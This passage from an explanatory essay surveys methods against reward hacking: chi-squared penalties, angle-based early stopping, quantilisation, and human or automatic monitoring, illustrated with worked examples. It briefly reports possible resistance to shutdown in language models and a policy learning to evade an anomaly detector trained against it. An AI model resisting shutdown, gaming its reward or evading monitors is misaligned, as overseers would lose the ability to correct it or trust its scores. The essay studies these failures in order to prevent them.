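This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have the heavy-tailed problem. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. The result also leaves the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores unexplained. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, as they do in the table. If so, the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

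Even an unbiased score isn't enough. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's error is normal with variance 4 when utility is within one standard deviation of the mean, and zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher proxy values then mostly selects outputs within that range that have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say average utility approaches zero. The limit should be 1, because outputs near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same proxy value, but utility stops improving in either case.

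### Penalising unfamiliar situations

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, greater than zero, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.)

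From this definition they derive a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of this remainder by at most √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of

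μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

over the new policy's visits, where μ is the share of visits that a policy makes to state s with action a, giving less weight to later visits. Whatever the remainder can't account for must be real:

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Suppose a new policy keeps only the 10% of the reference policy's situations with the lowest damage scores, and those scores are normally distributed. Then χ² is 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75. With a correlation of r = 0.9, the true gain is at least (1.75 − 0.44 × 3)/0.9 ≈ 0.5. With r = 0.7, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain. If the policy keeps only the lowest-scoring 1%, r must be above 0.96 to guarantee a true gain.

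The developer therefore maximises the proxy minus a different penalty, λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example with the exceptional outputs, r is 0.998. A policy that produced only those outputs would lower the score by 10, but its χ² would be about 100,000 and its penalty about 20, so it would do worse than no change. A policy that produced only the best 1% of outputs would lower the score by 2.7 with a penalty of 0.6, and true harm would fall by almost as much as the score.

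However, λ depends on the correlation r, which depends on the exceptions. A developer who estimated r from 1,000 ordinary outputs would probably see no exceptions, conclude that r was 1, and set the penalty to zero.

The new penalty also compares how often the trained policy and the reference policy visit each state, while the usual KL penalty compares only the actions they would choose in the same state. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ when a system holds long conversations or uses tools.

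Laidlaw and his co-authors compared the penalties on five tasks. Three are simulations from Pan and colleagues, with the rewards reversed in the diabetes task so that the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). For the penalties on visits, it shows the better of two versions, one that counts states alone and one that counts states with actions.

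| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

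Almost any penalty was much better than none. In the pandemic and diabetes tasks, switching from actions to visits made far more difference than switching from KL to χ², and KL did better than χ² in the pandemic task. In the chatbot task, χ² did better by 0.13, which is small given that the standard deviation across KL runs was 0.27. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by the true reward it produced. A developer who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way and might do worse.

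### When to stop

Early stopping requires a decision about when to end training, but no penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a geometric rule for making that decision. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's discounted visit counts, one for each combination of state and action. In a finite environment, these points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners represent policies that never randomise. Each reward increases fastest in one fixed direction across this shape, and the angle between two rewards' directions measures how differently they rank policies. If the angle is zero, the rankings are identical.

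Training on the proxy starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face and continues along it in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction. Once the path is more than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true reward falls.

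Suppose the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises by ‖R‖·cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R‖ is its steepest possible rate. If the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, the true reward's angle to the path is at most φ + θ. This is below 90° exactly when cos φ is greater than sin θ. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

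proxy gain per unit of distance < ‖R‖·sin θ

With θ = 5°, training can continue until the gain drops to 9% of the steepest rate, but with θ = 45° it has to stop at 71%.

The care home whose score gives distress a weight of 0.1, when the right weight is 0.2, is a simple test case. With injuries and distress as the axes, the angle between (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2) is 5.6°, which puts the threshold at 0.098. Preventing one injury while adding four units of distress lowers the score by 0.6 over a distance of √17, a rate of 0.146, so training continues. With five units of distress, the rate falls to the threshold, 0.5/√26 ≈ 0.098, and the trade no longer reduces true harm.

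The developer only has to know that the angle is at most 5.6°, not which weight is wrong. But the angle would be the same if the right weight on distress were about 0.002. Training would then stop at the same point and miss many worthwhile trades.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often over-optimisation happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as true, and mixed the two in varying proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

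When θ was set to the true angle, the stopping rule prevented the true reward from falling in every case. However, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, with smaller losses when the angle was small. The rule stops when *any* true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

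If the true angle is larger than the developer's bound, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. They also raise the possibility of collecting more judgements and refining the proxy when training reaches the stopping point, which would lose less of the possible gain.

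Maier and colleagues also suggest limiting optimisation indirectly, by restricting the model's capacity. The traffic simulation gives this some support, because only the larger networks learned to stop cars on the ramp. But a developer would have to know which size is too large, and a smaller model is also worse at the useful parts of its job.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without requiring the developer to estimate any angle or correlation. The developer starts with a trusted distribution of outputs, such as the answers of a chatbot with a good record. The system ranks these outputs by damage score and picks one at random from the lowest-scoring fraction q, weighted by their probabilities in the trusted distribution.

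Let P(x) be the trusted distribution's probability for output x, and Q(x) the new one. Outputs outside the chosen fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside keep their relative probabilities, which the system divides by q so that they add up to 1. So Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q, and for any cost c(x) that can't be negative,

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q)·Σ P(x)·c(x)

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted chatbot causes 0.02 units of harm per answer on average, the new system causes at most 0.2. It reaches 0.2 when all of the trusted chatbot's harm comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers.

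The proof makes no assumption about the score's errors, which can be heavy-tailed or depend on the harm. The cost can be something nobody measures. In the example with exceptional outputs, quantilising with q = 0.1 produces an exceptional output once in 10,000 times and lowers average harm by 1.75. The system's KL from the trusted distribution is log 10 ≈ 2.3. A different policy with the same KL could produce an exceptional output about a quarter of the time, so a cap on KL protects much less against rare disasters than quantilising does.

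Picking the best of n answers has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n drawn, so it is at most n times as likely to be picked as it is to come up in a single draw. Picking the best of 10 therefore multiplies expected harm of any kind by at most 10.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If that distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, quantilising with q = 0.1 may raise the chance to one in 100,000, which might be unacceptable. Repeated use also weakens the bound. A system that quantilises each of five successive actions separately could make a particular harmful sequence 10⁵ times as likely. Quantilising whole sequences limits the factor to 10, but the system then has to generate and score complete plans before acting.

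A smaller q can be worse even on average, because stronger selection can favour outputs with large errors. With the exceptional outputs, expected harm is 3.2 below average at q = 0.001 but 10 above average at q = 0.00001. The developer can use the bound to work out how bad a given q could be, but needs to know something about the errors to choose the best q.

### Evidence from outside the score

Each of these methods has a setting (β, r, θ or q) that the developer can't work out from the score. The score keeps improving after true welfare has peaked, as it did in the hospital ward, so a stopping rule has to use evidence other than the score.

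Neth recommends an informal version that he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop if true utility starts to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, whereas revising a score by the sensitivity of each attribute takes much more information. The method may never reach the best outcome, and it may not even improve on the starting point, since utility could fall from the first step.

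The first difficulty is noticing that welfare has fallen. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers from each of two versions of a chatbot, and the share of harmful answers has risen from 2% to 3%. Reviewers could easily miss this 50% increase, because the expected difference is only 1.4 times its standard error. With 4,000 answers from each version, it is 2.9 times the standard error.

Regular checks can also reveal harm too late. In the ward where the system takes half a unit of effort a week away from mobility, true harm falls from 10 to 9 in the first four weeks and rises to 10.8 in the next four. Staff who check every four weeks would see an improvement at week four and discover the decline at week eight, when patients were already worse off than at the start. A developer still testing a chatbot can go back to an earlier saved version, but the ward can't undo the weeks patients have spent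 in bed.

Neth adds that people may not know why welfare is falling. The proxy might be helping while something unrelated makes things worse. For example, researchers still disagreed years later about whether the American readmissions programme had added to deaths among heart failure patients.

Finally, people have to be able to stop the optimisation. Institutions may have legal or political reasons to keep pursuing a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence of such resistance in language models, though he says it is unclear how much is role-play. He thinks this problem is easier to solve than building the right proxy for every situation. That seems reasonable for a system in a test environment, but less so for one that many organisations already depend on.

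Automatic anomaly detection can reduce the work of human review. For example, Pan and colleagues' detectors compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people have checked, then give the new policy a suspicion score. The developer therefore doesn't need to measure the true reward during the test.

But this kind of detector measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether it is harmful. A policy that merges traffic better than the trusted one will also differ from it, and a harmful policy may differ very little at each step, like the one that gave slightly too little insulin. A high suspicion score is therefore a reason to inspect the policy, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

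A developer could add the detector's output to the training objective so that training removes suspicious behaviour automatically. Pan and colleagues mention this option but warn that the detector would then have to withstand being optimised against. The detector would also stop being independent evidence, because a low suspicion score could mean that the policy was safe or only that it had learned to avoid detection.

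A held-out measure can become a target even if it never enters the training objective. Using it to choose between versions leads to the optimiser's curse again. If reviewers check 1,000 answers from each of 20 chatbot versions that all give harmful answers 2% of the time, the version with the lowest measured rate will on average appear to have a rate of about 1.2%. A new sample of its answers would correct this, provided the developer doesn't choose again whenever the new result is disappointing.

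New samples don't correct errors that the reviewers make consistently. If reviewers overlook a certain kind of bad medical advice, versions that give more of it won't look any worse, and will look better if the advice is also more reassuring. But choosing among a few versions is fairly weak optimisation, and the best-of-n bound applies to it. If one training run in 1,000 produces a version that wrongly impresses the reviewers, choosing among 20 independent runs raises the chance of releasing such a version to at most 2%. The risk grows if the developer adjusts the training and checks the same measure hundreds of times, because each new version builds on what the reviewers liked before. Using one measure to choose between versions and another, with different reviewers, for a single final check would help limit this risk.
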